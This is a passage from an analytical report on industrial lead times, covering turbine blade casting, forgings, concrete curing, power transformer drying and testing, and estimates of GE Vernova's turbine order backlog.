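A blade of a new design takes far longer. Turbomachinery Magazine puts the lead time for first parts from a traditional foundry at up to 52 to 80 weeks for the most sophisticated castings. Drying and heat treatment cannot account for most of that time. The foundry also has to make metal dies for the wax and the core, cast trial blades, find the faults and change the dies. Rolls-Royce says that automated wax lines and faster inspection at its newer foundry in Rotherham halve the time needed to make a blade, though Foundry Management & Technology's *Rolls-Royce Starts Up Foundry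 for Turbine Blades* repeats the claim without a breakdown. Neither change speeds up shell drying or diffusion in the metal, so if the claim is right, handling and waiting took up much of the old process, even for established designs.

### A very large forging

A turbine blade is thin, so its slow steps come from drying and the movement of atoms. In a large forging, the thickness itself causes the delay. The centre of a steel rotor shaft 1.5 m in diameter takes about 11 hours to follow a temperature change at the surface. This is only about half of L² ÷ α, because heat can leave a round shaft on all sides.

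The forge has to wait several times for heat to cross the shaft. The press can shape only hot steel, so workers return the shaft to the furnace when it has cooled too much. Four heatings for forging, one for hardening, one for tempering and three full coolings make nine crossings, which take about 100 hours. Real furnaces need longer, because the outside of a cold shaft expands before the inside does and can crack the steel if it heats too fast. The original ingot also needs a day or more to solidify. A fair guess for all the heating and cooling is probably one to two weeks, not counting machining and testing.

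Hydrogen used to make this much worse. Liquid steel absorbs it from damp air and materials, and if it stays in a thick forging it can cause internal cracks days after the steel has cooled. Holding the steel at around 650 °C lets the hydrogen escape, but hydrogen spreads through iron roughly 200 times more slowly than heat does. By the same calculation, removing nine-tenths of it from the centre of the shaft would take more than three months. Steelmakers avoid this by exposing the liquid steel to a vacuum, which removes most of the hydrogen in well under a day.

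### Concrete

Concrete hardens because its cement reacts with water, not because it dries. This reaction, called hydration, forms a solid that grows around each cement grain and binds the sand and gravel together. The reaction is fast at first, but it slows as the solid thickens and water takes longer to reach the unreacted cement inside. It can continue for months or years.

Engineers usually specify the strength that concrete must reach at 28 days. Four weeks is a convenient interval because concrete has most of its strength by then, and the test falls on the same weekday as the pour. The concrete continues to gain strength afterward. An ordinary mix has about two-thirds of its 28-day strength after a week. A builder often needs much less than that to take off the forms or lift a panel, so not all 28 days belong on the critical path. Work can continue on a young floor as long as the floor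 can carry the load.

The maturity method estimates how strong a particular piece of concrete is from its temperature history. The most common version adds up

maturity = sum of (T − T₀) × hours

where T is the temperature of the concrete and T₀ is the temperature below which it practically stops hardening, often taken as −10 °C. Laboratory tests of the same mix show what strength goes with each value. Suppose a panel is strong enough to lift after 48 hours at 20 °C. Its maturity is then 30 × 48 = 1,440 degree-hours. At 5 °C it would need 96 hours to get there, and at 50 °C only 24. With a sensor in the concrete, the builder can lift the panel when it is ready and doesn't have to wait for a fixed number of days.

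Factories that make concrete parts speed up hardening by curing them in steam or warm, moist air, often at 60 to 70 °C, so that they can empty a mould every day. But concrete that hardened hot is usually weaker at 28 days than the same mix cured at room temperature, because the solid forms too quickly to spread evenly between the cement grains. The maturity formula does not account for this loss. Much above 70 °C, the heat can also disturb the normal reactions of the sulphate in the cement, so that crystals form months or years later and the concrete expands and cracks.

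Fast-setting mixes have similar problems. Finely ground cement reacts faster but also gives off heat faster. Calcium chloride speeds up the reaction but corrodes steel reinforcement. High-alumina cement reaches in about a day the strength that ordinary cement reaches in a month, but its crystals slowly change into denser ones, leaving pores that weaken the concrete. This weakening contributed to the collapse of school roofs in Britain in 1973 and 1974.

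The thickness rule also limits how fast a thick concrete wall can cure. Hydration warms the concrete from the inside, and with α at about 1 mm² per second, heat takes about three days to escape from a wall one metre thick. If the surface cools and shrinks while the core is still hot, the wall can crack. A faster reaction releases the same heat in less time, which makes cracking more likely.

### Fixed waits in a module factory

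*SLAB* (Zhang, Kannan and Zhang, 2026), a scheduling paper submitted in July 2026, shows how such waits affect a whole factory. It covers factories in Singapore that build room-sized modules, complete with tiles and paint, for stacking into towers. Each module visits about 20 stations. After some of them it has to be set aside to wait, which frees the station for the next module.

Zhang and colleagues model three such waits. Concrete cures for 24 to 48 hours after casting, each coat of paint dries for 12 to 24 hours, and a wet room holds water for 24 to 48 hours after waterproofing to check for leaks. The concrete cures for far less than 28 days because the module only has to be strong enough to move on. The length of the leak test depends on how long the inspectors want to look for leaks, not on chemistry, so a more sensitive test might shorten it.

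For one modelled order of five modules on 25 stations, an optimising program found that the shortest possible schedule was 100 hours without the waits and 198 hours with them. A simple first-in-first-out plan that ignored the waits, then pushed every step back until they fitted, took 243 hours. The same rule took 206 hours when it included the waits from the start.

The team estimated the durations from building codes and data sheets, not from factory measurements, so the exact doubling means little. The pattern across order sizes is more useful because it depends less on the exact durations. The times in this table come from a scheduling program that the team trained, except for the last column, which comes from a simple rule that always picks the shortest job first.

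| Modules in the order | Time to finish (hours) | Hours per module | Share of idle time spent queuing for a station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 211 | 21 | 15% |
| 20 | 255 | 13 | 31% |
| 50 | 415 | 8 | 63% |
| 80 | 570 | 7 | 73% |

In a small order, modules wait mostly for concrete to cure and paint to dry. In a large order, they wait mostly for a free station, as wafers do, and more stations would help. Better planning helps less than faster curing and drying or more stations would. The trained program beat the shortest-job rule by 2% on ten modules and by 8% on 80.

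### Ways round the limit

A buyer who cannot accept such a wait can choose hotter or higher-pressure processing, thinner parts, another material or method, or processing more parts in parallel.

Heat speeds up chemical reactions, as in the steam curing of concrete, and the movement of atoms. In metals, the melting point limits the temperature, but pressure can also shorten the treatment. Researchers cut the first stage of treating MC-NG, a newer single-crystal alloy, from 18 hours to six by adding a step of hot isostatic pressing (squeezing the part from all sides with hot gas). The pressure also closes pores, which the long standard treatment tends to enlarge.

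Kügelgen, whose company sells drying machines, took a similar approach to drying ceramic shells. He blew very dry air at up to 12 m per second over the slowly turning shell and used infrared lamps to offset the cooling from evaporation. A layer dried in 30 minutes instead of 24 hours, and a seven-layer shell was ready in less than four hours. An earlier attempt with a vacuum had also removed the water quickly, but the shell broke apart at the next dip. These are the seller's figures, and they are not entirely consistent, since he also gives a speedup of 20 times, while going from 24 hours to 30 minutes is 48 times faster. He claims that the shells were also stronger, and a foundry expert he quotes expected every major foundry to use the method within five years. Yet in 2025 Gancarczyk and colleagues still dried their mould for three days, and Małek and colleagues still describe slow, gentle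 drying as normal practice. If the method were as fast and free of drawbacks as he says, it would probably have spread further by now.

In theory, making parts thinner saves the most time, because halving the thickness cuts the cooling time to a quarter. By the formula, Hoover Dam, about 200 m thick at its base, would have needed around 300 years to cool if poured as one block. Its builders poured it in layers about 1.5 m deep and ran cold water through steel pipes in the concrete, so the heat had less than a metre to travel. The formula gives about a week for that distance, though in practice the water needed longer to carry all the heat away. For turbine blades, *Improved Quality and Economics of Investment Castings by Liquid Metal Cooling* (2000) describes a method in which the mould sinks into a bath of liquid metal, such as tin, instead of an empty cold chamber. The blade freezes faster,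 its dendrites grow closer together, and the later heat treatment takes less time. The researchers tried the method on full-size power-station turbine blades. However, faster freezing does not guarantee a better blade. In tests by Gancarczyk and colleagues, which covered only a few blades, the one with the best creep resistance after heat treatment was one they had withdrawn at the slower speed.

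Changing the material can avoid a slow step, but the slower material may have other advantages. Shells with an alcohol-based binder dried two to three times as fast as today's water-based ones, according to Kügelgen, and foundries gave them up mainly because of limits on workers' exposure to fumes. A newer method prints the ceramic mould directly, without wax or dipping. In Foundry Management & Technology's *Molding Concept May Speed Investment Casting*, its developer, Das, reports that a prototype made six blade moulds in six hours, and expects the time from design to test part to fall from a year to about a week. Honeywell took seven to eight weeks to print a mould, cast the blade and test it, compared with up to two years by the usual route, according to *Honeywell 3D Prints Ceramic Molds for Turbine Blades*. Most of the saving must come from doing without dies, since the metal still has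 to solidify and be heat-treated.

Parallel production is the easiest option, and factories use it routinely. The Derby foundry has 41 furnaces for casting blades and makes 300,000 blades a year, or about 820 a day. Withdrawal and heat treatment still take as long for each blade as they would for one made alone, so a buyer who needs a single blade gains nothing from the other 40 furnaces. A buyer who needs 1,000 could get the last one little more than a day after the first, if the foundry had the moulds ready and set every other order aside.

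## Large power transformers: winding, drying, standing and testing

Building a large power transformer takes weeks of skilled handwork, followed by several steps that take time but little labor. The finished core and coils dry in a vacuum oven, soak in oil and then stand until the maker considers them safe to test. This section uses the example of a transformer of about 300 MVA (megavolt-amperes, a measure of how much power it can carry), enough for a mid-sized gas power station. In 2011 such a unit weighed about 185 American tons and cost around $2.5 million before transport, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

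### Design, core and coils

Designers weigh the price of copper and steel against the electricity the transformer will waste over its life. The unit must also suit the factory's equipment and be small enough to ship. A maker that has already built the same design can skip most of this work. Some American utilities therefore commit to one maker for two to five years, and DOE notes that the maker can produce and ship later transformers faster than the first.

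The core is a frame of thin steel sheets that carries the magnetic field between the coils. A transformer of 300 to 500 MVA needs 77 to 100 tonnes of this steel. According to Siemens' 2017 brochure *Power transformers*, workers at the company's factories stack the sheets by hand. The sheets are at most 0.3 mm thick, so a part of the core one metre thick has more than 3,000 layers.

A coil winder guides paper-insulated copper conductor onto a turning lathe. A three-phase transformer has at least six coils, a high-voltage and a low-voltage one for each phase, and a factory with enough lathes and winders can make several at once. Siemens then presses each coil, dries it, soaks it in oil and corrects its dimensions if necessary, so part of the drying happens while other coils are still being wound.

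Next, workers lower the coils over the legs of the core, close the frame at the top and connect the coils to the tap changer, a switch that adjusts the voltage. Engineers call this assembly the active part. Meanwhile, another shop or an outside supplier welds the tank.

### Drying

Paper, wood and pressboard (a thick, dense board made from the same fibres as paper) hold the coils in place and insulate them, but they absorb water from the air. At 25 °C and 60% humidity they can reach 7.5% water by weight, according to Karhade's 2016 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Influence of Moisture in Insulating Paper on Reducing Post-impregnation Standing Time*. Suppliers often deliver them at about 5%. Manufacturers aim for less than 0.5% before shipping the transformer, and as little as 0.1% for some voltage classes, according to Steeves's *Vapor phase transformer drying*.

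Water weakens the insulation. When a transformer heats up, water moves from the paper into the oil, and if it moves fast enough it forms bubbles. Gas withstands much less voltage than oil or paper, so small sparks, called partial discharges, can jump across a bubble while the insulation around it still holds. Over time they can destroy the insulation and cause a short circuit. According to Karhade's thesis, this becomes a danger above about 3% water.

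Many factories use vapour-phase drying. Workers move the active part into a vacuum chamber, put temperature sensors at various depths in the insulation and pump out the air. The equipment then sprays the active part with a hot solvent similar to kerosene, which heats it and drains into a pool for reheating. The low pressure reduces water's boiling point, so water starts to leave the insulation while it is still warming up. Pumps draw the vapour into a condenser.

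This wet phase removes 90% to 95% of the water, according to Steeves, whose company supplies drying equipment. Insulation that started at 5% water would then be at 0.25% to 0.5%, already close to the target. The operators then drain the solvent and lower the pressure further, and the heat stored in the metal drives off the remaining water and solvent. If the active part contains ten tonnes of insulation, drying it from 5% to 0.5% removes about 450 litres of water.

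In Steeves's example cycle, the wet phase lasted about 105 hours, until every sensor had reached at least 110 °C and the expected amount of water had come out. The final vacuum took additional time. He does not give the transformer's size, and a larger one would need longer, so 105 hours should not be read as an average. During the final vacuum, operators can estimate the remaining water from the temperature and pressure, or from the dew point of the vapour leaving the chamber, which should fall to −30 °C or below. These measurements determine when drying ends, although many factories also set a minimum time.

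Hotter drying would be faster, but heat breaks down the fibres in the paper. Siemens dries at 130 °C. Drying time grows roughly with the square of the thickness, so thick boards and blocks probably delay the process more than paper does. A maker can use thinner parts where the design allows, or dry the thick ones separately and soak them in oil before assembly.

Hot-air drying is slower than vapour-phase drying because the air must finish heating the active part before the pumps lower the pressure, while vapour-phase drying does both at once. It is hard to say how much longer it takes for a large transformer. Rindlisbacher and von Ah (2005) write in *Cut and dry* that hot air takes at least twice as long as low-frequency heating, a third method that warms the coils by passing a slowly alternating current through them. Their example is 80 hours for a small transformer. Both worked for a company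 that sold low-frequency equipment.

They also give figures for large transformers that have become damp on site, where there is no oven. Circulating hot oil removes about 2.5 litres of water a day, and low-frequency heating combined with a hot oil spray removes about 20. An oven that removed 450 litres in 105 hours would average about 100 litres a day. The comparison favours the oven a little, because the insulation in a damp transformer usually starts out drier than new insulation in a factory oven, and the last of the water leaves most slowly. Even so, drying a transformer on site can take weeks.

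### Tightening and oil filling

The insulation shrinks as it dries, which loosens the coils. Workers tighten the active part again while it is still over 100 °C, then lower it into the tank. They have to hurry because dry paper quickly absorbs moisture from the factory air. In Karhade's thesis, the practical maximum time between the oven and the tank is 24 hours, and four hours is close to ideal.

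The workers then fit the power-line bushings and the other external equipment. A pump holds the tank under vacuum for about 24 hours to remove air from the pores of the insulation and some of the water it picked up during tightening. Hot, dry oil then flows in under vacuum. Heating thins the oil, so it enters small pores more easily. Irahhauten (2015), in *Optimization of the Impregnation Process of Cellulose Materials*, an earlier Delft thesis, gives at least 48 hours for this step.

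### Standing time and the Delft experiments

After being filled with oil, the transformer stands for 10 to 14 days, depending on its voltage, before the first high-voltage test. According to Irahhauten, dense board needs time to soak through, and the water at the boundary between the board and the oil needs time to reach equilibrium. Testing the transformer sooner might damage it.

A standing transformer also takes up floor space that the factory could use to build another. By Little's law, a factory that finishes 40 transformers a year and lets each stand for 12 days has 1.3 transformers standing on average. That is not much space in a large hall, so shorter standing would probably help the individual buyer more than it would raise the factory's output.

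TU Delft's *Optimization of impregnation process for HV transformers* describes a project to shorten the standing time. Irahhauten first examined pressboard and laminated wood. Karhade reports that the oil soaked into them with a time constant (the time to get about two-thirds of the way) of hours rather than days. Dry board that the oil had not yet filled completely showed no partial discharges at the fields (voltage per millimetre of insulation) used in factory tests, because the empty pores were too small for a spark.

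In later tests, material that had not dried completely produced discharges right after oil filling, but none after standing for a week. Moisture therefore seemed a better explanation for the standing time than slow soaking.

Karhade then asked whether paper could be the cause. Paper is thin, but a transformer contains a lot of it. Some is deep inside the coils, where water can't easily get out, and some is on leads exposed to the air. The transformer maker Royal SMIT commissioned the work and took part in it.

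In the first experiment, he measured how quickly paper absorbs and loses water. He wrapped small metal cylinders in 1.4 mm of presspaper (a smooth, dense paper) or in 3 or 6 mm of crêped presspaper, which is softer and stretches round corners. He made three samples of each kind, dried them in an oven and put them in a chamber at 60 °C and 75% humidity for 24 hours to imitate tightening on an unusually humid day. The paper absorbed nearly 8% water within about seven hours. In a vacuum at room temperature, its water content fell to about 2% after seven hours and 1.0–1.3% after 24. Another 24 hours removed almost no more water.

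In the second experiment, Karhade looked for discharges. Steel bars 30 cm long, wrapped in about 1 to 3 mm of paper, represented the insulated parts of a winding. A wooden frame pressed on the paper of some bars as hard as the clamps in a real transformer do. He dried the bars, put them in the humid chamber and then under vacuum, and covered them with dry oil at 70 °C. Each bar had five places for an electrode. He tested the first place right after filling and the others on the next four working days, following the voltage steps of the standard factory test, including its full hour at high voltage.

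The paper insulation in a real transformer has to withstand about 6 kV per millimetre during the factory test. Karhade tested the first two bars at that level and the next three at 12 kV per millimetre. Four of the five had spent 24 hours in humid air and only four hours under vacuum, which should have left them with about 2.6% water. He thought the discharges at one of the 25 places were worth investigating. They reached about 7 picocoulombs (pC, a unit of electric charge), far below the 250 pC allowed in a transformer's factory test. Another bar prepared in the same way had none.

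He then raised the voltage on other bars until discharges began. Presspaper that had been through the same humid air and short vacuum withstood more than 20 kV per millimetre. Crêped presspaper withstood 8 kV right after filling and more than 10 a day later. Presspaper saturated with moisture did much worse. Two places on one bar broke down at about 3 kV per millimetre, and the other three began to discharge at 3.5 to 5.6 kV, with higher values after longer standing.

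Karhade concluded that paper does not determine the standing time. A transformer would not need to stand at all if presspaper were its only solid insulation and partial discharge its only test. He also argued that damp wood was harmless, because designers put wood where the field is weak. That leaves thick pressboard as the most likely reason to wait. His tests used small samples and one kind of oil, and a real transformer goes through several other high-voltage tests before the partial discharge test.

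Some of the 10 to 14 days of standing is therefore probably a safety margin. In the earlier tests, damp material showed no discharges after a week. The water may have settled sooner, though it could take longer in the thickest blocks of a real transformer. Karhade suggests reducing the need for standing by tightening the active part faster and in a very dry room.

Makers have good reason to be cautious, since they risk a unit worth millions and discharges that nobody notices could shorten its working life. Saving time is a weaker reason. If a failed test adds 60 days of repairs and repeated drying, standing ten days longer saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of failure by more than about 17 percentage points, which seems a lot for a transformer that has dried properly. A buyer who puts speed first might skip the extra ten days, especially with several transformers on order,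 but the maker would probably want the buyer to accept the risk of damage first.

Later research on impregnation also covers other insulating liquids. *Study of the Impregnation of Power-Transformer Cellulosic Materials With Dielectric Ester Oils*, by Sanz, Sancibrian and colleagues (2021), responds to engineers' limited knowledge of esters, which are more biodegradable than mineral oil. Natural esters are thicker than mineral oil and soak into dense board less easily, so a transformer filled with one may need to stand longer.

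### Tests, failures and shared equipment

The factory tests check whether the insulation can survive the overvoltages of several decades in service. The first tests simulate lightning strikes and the surges caused by switching on the network. Further tests apply alternating voltages above the normal level, and the last of these holds the transformer at 1.58 times its normal voltage for an hour while instruments measure partial discharges. The transformer passes if the discharges stay below 250 pC, do not keep rising and drop below 100 pC when the voltage is reduced. Other tests measure the voltage ratio, the losses and, for a new design, how hot the transformer gets under load.

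The high-voltage tests take only hours. Most of the testing time probably goes into moving the transformer, connecting it and changing the set-up between tests. Siemens assembles the whole transformer for testing, so the bushings must arrive before then.

After a serious failure, workers may have to drain the oil and lift out the active part to find the fault. The insulation absorbs water during the repair and has to be dried in the oven again. CIGRE's *Condition of cellulose insulation in oil immersed transformers after factory acceptance test*, a 2024 report by an international association of power engineers, confirms that problems in the factory tests sometimes require repeated drying. Going by the durations in the table below, repeating every step from the oven to the end of the tests would take about a month, plus the time for the repair.

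CIGRE notes that the international standards set no numerical limit for the water in a new transformer's insulation. A buyer in a hurry could therefore agree to somewhat damper insulation, but this would probably shorten the transformer's service life.

Ovens and test bays are expensive and each transformer needs them for only a few days, so all the orders in a factory share them. If a transformer occupies the test bay for seven days, one bay can handle about 52 a year. At 85% utilisation, Kingman's formula gives an average wait of 25 days if transformers arrive at random and test times vary moderately (a = 1, s = 0.5). Factories plan the order of work, which makes arrivals more regular, and with a = 0.3 the wait drops to about a week. A transformer that fails its test disrupts the schedule for those behind it. A buyer in a hurry could pay to go first, as with a hot lot in a chip factory.

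After the tests, workers drain the oil and remove the radiators, bushings and other attachments for transport. Moving the transformer by road requires permits from every state on the route. The authorities may also inspect the bridges, and the police may have to close roads. The buyer can apply for permits while the factory is winding the coils, so the permits need not add to the lead time.

### The critical path

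The table gives a rough schedule for the 300 MVA transformer, assuming that steel and copper are in stock and no other order delays it. For the steps with guessed durations, the actual time depends mostly on how many people and machines the factory assigns to them.

| Step | Days | Basis for the duration | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 42 | guess | none |
| Core stacking | 14 | guess | with winding |
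| Winding | 42 | guess | with core and tank |
| Tank | 42 | guess | with winding and assembly |
| Assembly of core and coils | 21 | guess | with tank |
| Drying | 6 | Steeves's 105 hours, plus an allowance for loading and final vacuum | none |
| Tightening and lowering into the tank | 1 | Karhade | none |
| Fitting bushings, vacuum | 3 | Karhade's 24 hours of vacuum, plus a guess | none |
| Oil filling and soaking | 2 | Irahhauten | none |
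| Standing | 12 | Irahhauten's 10 to 14 days | none |
| Tests | 7 | guess | none |
| Draining and dismantling | 7 | guess | none |

The steps add up to 199 days, or 143 days (4.7 months) without the core and the tank, which are not on the critical path. Drying, tightening, vacuum, oil filling and standing take 24 of the 143 days. Design, winding and assembly take 105, so most of the process time in this schedule depends on people's work.

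Bushings have a lead time of up to five months, which can make the schedule much longer. According to DOE, makers usually customise them for each transformer, and in 2014 the United States had few such makers. In this schedule the factory needs them on day 112. If it orders them on the first day and they take five months, they arrive around day 152, and the transformer is ready on day 183 instead of 143. If it orders them only when the design is complete, the total is 225 days. A factory could avoid this delay by stocking common types, but its designers would then have to choose from those types.

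### The 2010 lead times and the fastest builds

The shortest lead times of 2010, about five months from American producers, are a check on these guesses. Because they include any order queue and the wait for parts, the process time for an ordinary large transformer can't have been much more than five months at the fastest producers. The schedule's 4.7 months barely fits, which suggests that some of the guesses are too long.

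Some transformers take longer than five months. DOE also gives 18 to 24 months for periods of high demand and up to five years in extreme cases, when the maker can't get key parts or the design needs a lot of new engineering. In both cases, most of the wait is for something other than the steps in the table.

The fastest delivery that Siemens describes in its brochure took 5.5 months, for a 318 MVA transformer sent from its factory in Zagreb, Croatia, to a power station in the Philippines. Transport by cargo plane helped shorten the delivery. Siemens calls the time extremely short, so its other customers presumably waited longer. The company does not say whether the factory already had a suitable design or put this order ahead of others.

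A factory that put all its other work aside could probably go much faster. Suppose it has a finished design and all the parts, and its winders work three shifts instead of one. Winding might then take 14 days, assembly ten, and the tests and the dismantling four each. The other steps take as long as before, so the total is 56 days, a third of the time for the Zagreb order. If the buyer accepts three days of standing, the total falls to 47 days. This estimate is optimistic, because only so many people can work on one active part at once, and tired winders make mistakes that may not show until the test.

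Delivery times for parts affect the finish date more than extra shifts do. If the bushings still arrived five months after the order, the same crash programme would finish the transformer on day 177, only six days sooner than the ordinary schedule.

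## Measuring the order queue from backlog and output

The 300 MVA transformer in the last section needed about five months of work, but buyers of large transformers have waited two years or more. Most of the difference is time spent in the order queue. An outsider can estimate that time by dividing the maker's backlog by its output, or by comparing lead times for the same product at different dates or in different places.

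### Backlog divided by output

Little's law gives the average wait in a steady system, but a new customer wants to know how long the factory will need to finish everything ahead of her. If output is constant, that is simply the backlog divided by output. If output is changing, she can add up the planned output year by year until the total equals the backlog:

backlog today = total output between today and her turn

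The American manufacturer GE Vernova publishes enough data to try this on gas turbines. It counts them by generating capacity in gigawatts (GW), and a large gas power station produces roughly 1 GW. On its July 2026 earnings call, GE Vernova (2026) reported 116 GW under contract at the end of June. Firm orders made up 53 GW, and the other 63 GW were slot reservations, which customers pay for to hold a place in future production before they sign a firm order. The company had shipped 3 GW in the previous three months. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said output would reach 5 GW a quarter from July, or 20 GW a year, and rise to 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030.

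By the end of September the total was 122 GW, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports 52 GW of contracts signed since January. GE Vernova (2026) reported in April that it had signed 21 GW in the first quarter. It signed another 20 GW in the second, which leaves 11 GW for the third. Since the total grew by 6 GW in the third quarter, the factories must have shipped about 5 GW, as planned.

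The table gives the time needed to work off everything under contract, firm or reserved. The plan has no figure for 2029, so the last row assumes 27 GW.

| Assumed output | 116 GW at the end of June 2026 | 122 GW at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the last quarter's shipments | 9.7 years (early 2036) | 6.1 years (late 2032) |
| 20 GW a year throughout | 5.8 years (spring 2032) | 6.1 years (late 2032) |
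| Rising to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 | 4.7 years (early 2031) | 4.8 years (mid-2031) |

The June figure in the last row assumes output of 10 GW for the rest of 2026, 20 in 2027, 24 in 2028, 27 in 2029 and 30 in 2030. That makes 111 GW, and the remaining 5 GW take two months of 2031. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July the company was taking reservations for 2031, so the estimate with rising output comes closest to the date customers were given. If output stopped rising at 24 GW a year, the June queue would end in the summer of 2031.

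The first row shows why using the latest quarter can mislead. Between June and September the queue got longer, but the estimate fell by more than three years because the factories sped up. A single quarter can also be unusual for reasons unrelated to capacity, such as a few large machines shipping a week late.

### How fast the wait grows

Helbing's formula, from the first section, gives the change in the wait without a total for the whole queue. An order signed now will leave the factory in 2031 or later, when output should be 30 GW a year. Customers signed 20 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 80 GW a year, so the wait was growing by 80 ÷ 30 − 1 = 1.7 years per year, or five months in that quarter. In the third quarter, at 11 GW, it grew by between one and two months. It would shrink only if customers signed less than 7.5 GW a quarter.

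A year earlier the queue was much shorter. At the end of September 2025, GE Vernova (2025) had 62 GW in orders and reservations. With output of about 3 GW a quarter until mid-2026 and the planned output after that, a customer who joined the queue in September 2025 would get a turbine around the end of 2028, a little over three years later. A customer who joined in September 2026 would get one in mid-2031, about two and a half years after the first customer.

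GE Vernova's forecasts of the total were too low. According to Utility Dive (2025), Strazik expected it to approach 70 GW by December 2025. On 9 December, GE Vernova (2025) expected about 80 GW, and the total at the end of the year was 83 GW. The company has since raised its forecast for the end of 2026 from 125 to 130 GW.

In December 2026 Strazik forecast an order queue of at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, about 90 GW of it firm, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards* (2026). If output stays at 30 GW a year after 2030, the factories will make 141 GW between 2028 and 2032, so 150 GW would last until the spring of 2033. HeadTopics' *GE VERNOVA*, a summary of a German news report, reports Strazik as saying that production would then be practically sold out through 2032. The two dates are close, but both depend on an output plan the company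 has yet to carry out.

### Orders that may not hold

Any slot reservation in the total might never become an order. In the extreme case where none of the 63 GW reserved in June did, only the 53 GW of firm orders would remain, and they would run out around the end of 2028. If half of the reservations lapsed, the queue would end about a year earlier than in the table. Strazik says that most of these projects are on schedule, and he expected firm orders to overtake reservations in the second half of 2026. He has an interest in saying so, but the company also turns a reservation into an order only when the customer has a workable schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction firm. Firm orders are therefore probably more reliable than they would be if they required only a signature.

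Even a large contract that the customer has partly paid for can become uncertain. GE Vernova agreed to supply the Japanese investment group SoftBank with equipment for a power station and data centre in Ohio that needs just under 8 GW. In November 2026 SoftBank booked a $3.7 billion charge after revising its equipment purchases for several data-centre projects, including that one. Reuters reports that GE Vernova had already collected more than half of the contract's cash value, although deliveries will pick up only in 2028 and 2029. If the whole contract were cancelled, customers behind it in the queue would move up by about three months.

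Duplicate orders are harder to see. A developer worried about delivery can reserve turbines from GE Vernova and also from Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the other two large makers, and later keep whichever comes first. Two developers may also reserve turbines for the same data centre, which only one of them will supply. Each maker's backlog is then correct, but the sum of the three probably overstates world demand for turbines because it counts some power stations twice. Deposits discourage duplicate orders but do not rule them out, because losing a deposit may cost less than a year's delay.

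### What the units hide

Measuring a queue in gigawatts counts one 500 MW turbine as the same amount of work as ten 50 MW turbines, though the ten small ones probably take longer to build. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova shipped 16 aeroderivatives, which are smaller turbines based on aircraft engines, and 13 heavy-duty turbines for large power stations. Customers ordered 61 aeroderivatives and 52 heavy-duty turbines in that quarter. Orders were about four times shipments for both types when counted in machines. Contracts, including reservations, were nearly seven times shipments when measured in gigawatts. Dividing the queue by shipments in gigawatts tends to overstate the wait when the largest machines make up more of the queue than of recent shipments.

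Aeroderivative and heavy-duty turbines also have separate queues. Strazik described customers who take aeroderivatives first and run them until their heavy-duty turbines arrive, and he mentioned a gap of 24 months between the two shipments. He added that an aeroderivative may need six months on site before it runs, while a heavy-duty turbine may need 18 months after it leaves the factory. A heavy-duty turbine that ships in 2031 might therefore not produce power until 2032 or 2033.

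Money is an even less reliable unit for measuring the queue. GE Vernova's total backlog at the end of September was $197 billion, and dividing it by the roughly $47 billion of revenue the company expected for 2026 suggests a wait of 4.2 years. But $93 billion of that backlog is service work on turbines and other equipment, much of it under agreements that last for many years. According to finanzen.at's *GE Vernova's Backlog Hit $197 Billion and the Stock Fell Anyway* (2026), the company expects to turn 97% of its $104 billion equipment backlog into revenue within five years, and about a third within one. At a third a year, the equipment queue would last three years. This figure includes grid equipment and wind turbines and excludes reservations, so it is a rough check on the two and a half years that the firm turbine orders alone would take.

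Rising prices also distort the figure. Turbine orders in the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more than those of late 2025. If the orders in a backlog are priced 20% higher than the goods now leaving the factory, a three-year queue appears to be 3.6 years long.

### A date on a calendar

Turbine customers book a production slot for the year they expect their site to be ready, rather than taking the next available machine. A slot in 2029 may therefore still be free while others are buying slots in 2031, and a "sold out" date does not always mean that every earlier slot is taken. Dividing backlog by output assumes there are no such gaps, so it can overstate the wait for a customer who would take any slot.

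The maker also decides how far ahead to sell. When an analyst asked in July about 2032 and 2033, Strazik said talks were under way but the company needed more time before it could say when it would sign contracts for 2032. A maker that hasn't opened a year for sale can be "sold out" earlier than one with the same factory that sells further ahead. A maker can also keep some slots back for regular customers or to get a better price.

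GE Vernova expects to use part of its new capacity for major overhauls of its largest turbines, the HA type, by the middle of the 2030s. Each HA turbine needs one about every four years. In July, 130 were in operation and 325 were either commissioned or under contract. An estimate that runs into the 2030s should therefore not count all 30 GW a year as available to new buyers.

### Transformer lead times since 2021

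Transformer manufacturers rarely publish their backlogs or output, but buyers know how long they waited, so lead times can be compared directly. Wood Mackenzie's average rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to about 120 weeks in 2024.

The process time was about the same at both dates, so subtracting the earlier lead time from the later one removes it. The remaining 70 weeks are mostly queue or missing parts. Unlike backlog divided by output, this difference already allows for design work and parts deliveries that overlap with the queue, because they had to fit into 50 weeks in 2021.

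The whole queue is longer than 70 weeks. If the work takes about 20 weeks, as in the schedule for the 300 MVA transformer, then up to 30 weeks of the 2021 figure were already waiting time. About 100 of the 120 weeks in 2024 were avoidable if the five-month deliveries of 2010 are the benchmark. Part of the difference may come from the mix of products, since buyers who need larger units or unusual voltages wait longer, and the average can rise when more of them order.

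Figures from GE Vernova, which also makes transformers, allow a rough estimate for 2026. Its electrification business had an equipment backlog of $41 billion at the end of June, against expected revenue of $14.5 to $15 billion for the year. Dividing the backlog by revenue gives a queue of 2.8 years, or about 145 weeks. If revenue rises steadily to the $20 billion a year that the company expects by 2028, the queue would last about 2.3 years, or 120 weeks, which is no shorter than in 2024.

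The estimate agrees with Wood Mackenzie's figure partly by luck. The backlog includes switchgear and whole substations. The revenue includes some service work, which makes the wait look shorter than it is, while the higher prices of recent orders make it look longer. It is clearer that the wait is growing than how long it is, since orders in the second quarter were 1.7 times revenue and the equipment backlog had grown by about $17 billion in a year.

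### Comparing places

The same kind of comparison can be made between factories that make the same transformer in different countries. People in the industry quote waits of about 12 months in Asia and up to 60 months in the West. The transformer goes through the same drying and testing in both places, so process time cannot explain a difference of four years. In 2010, foreign producers took one to four months longer than American ones to deliver to the United States, so distance accounts for months at most.

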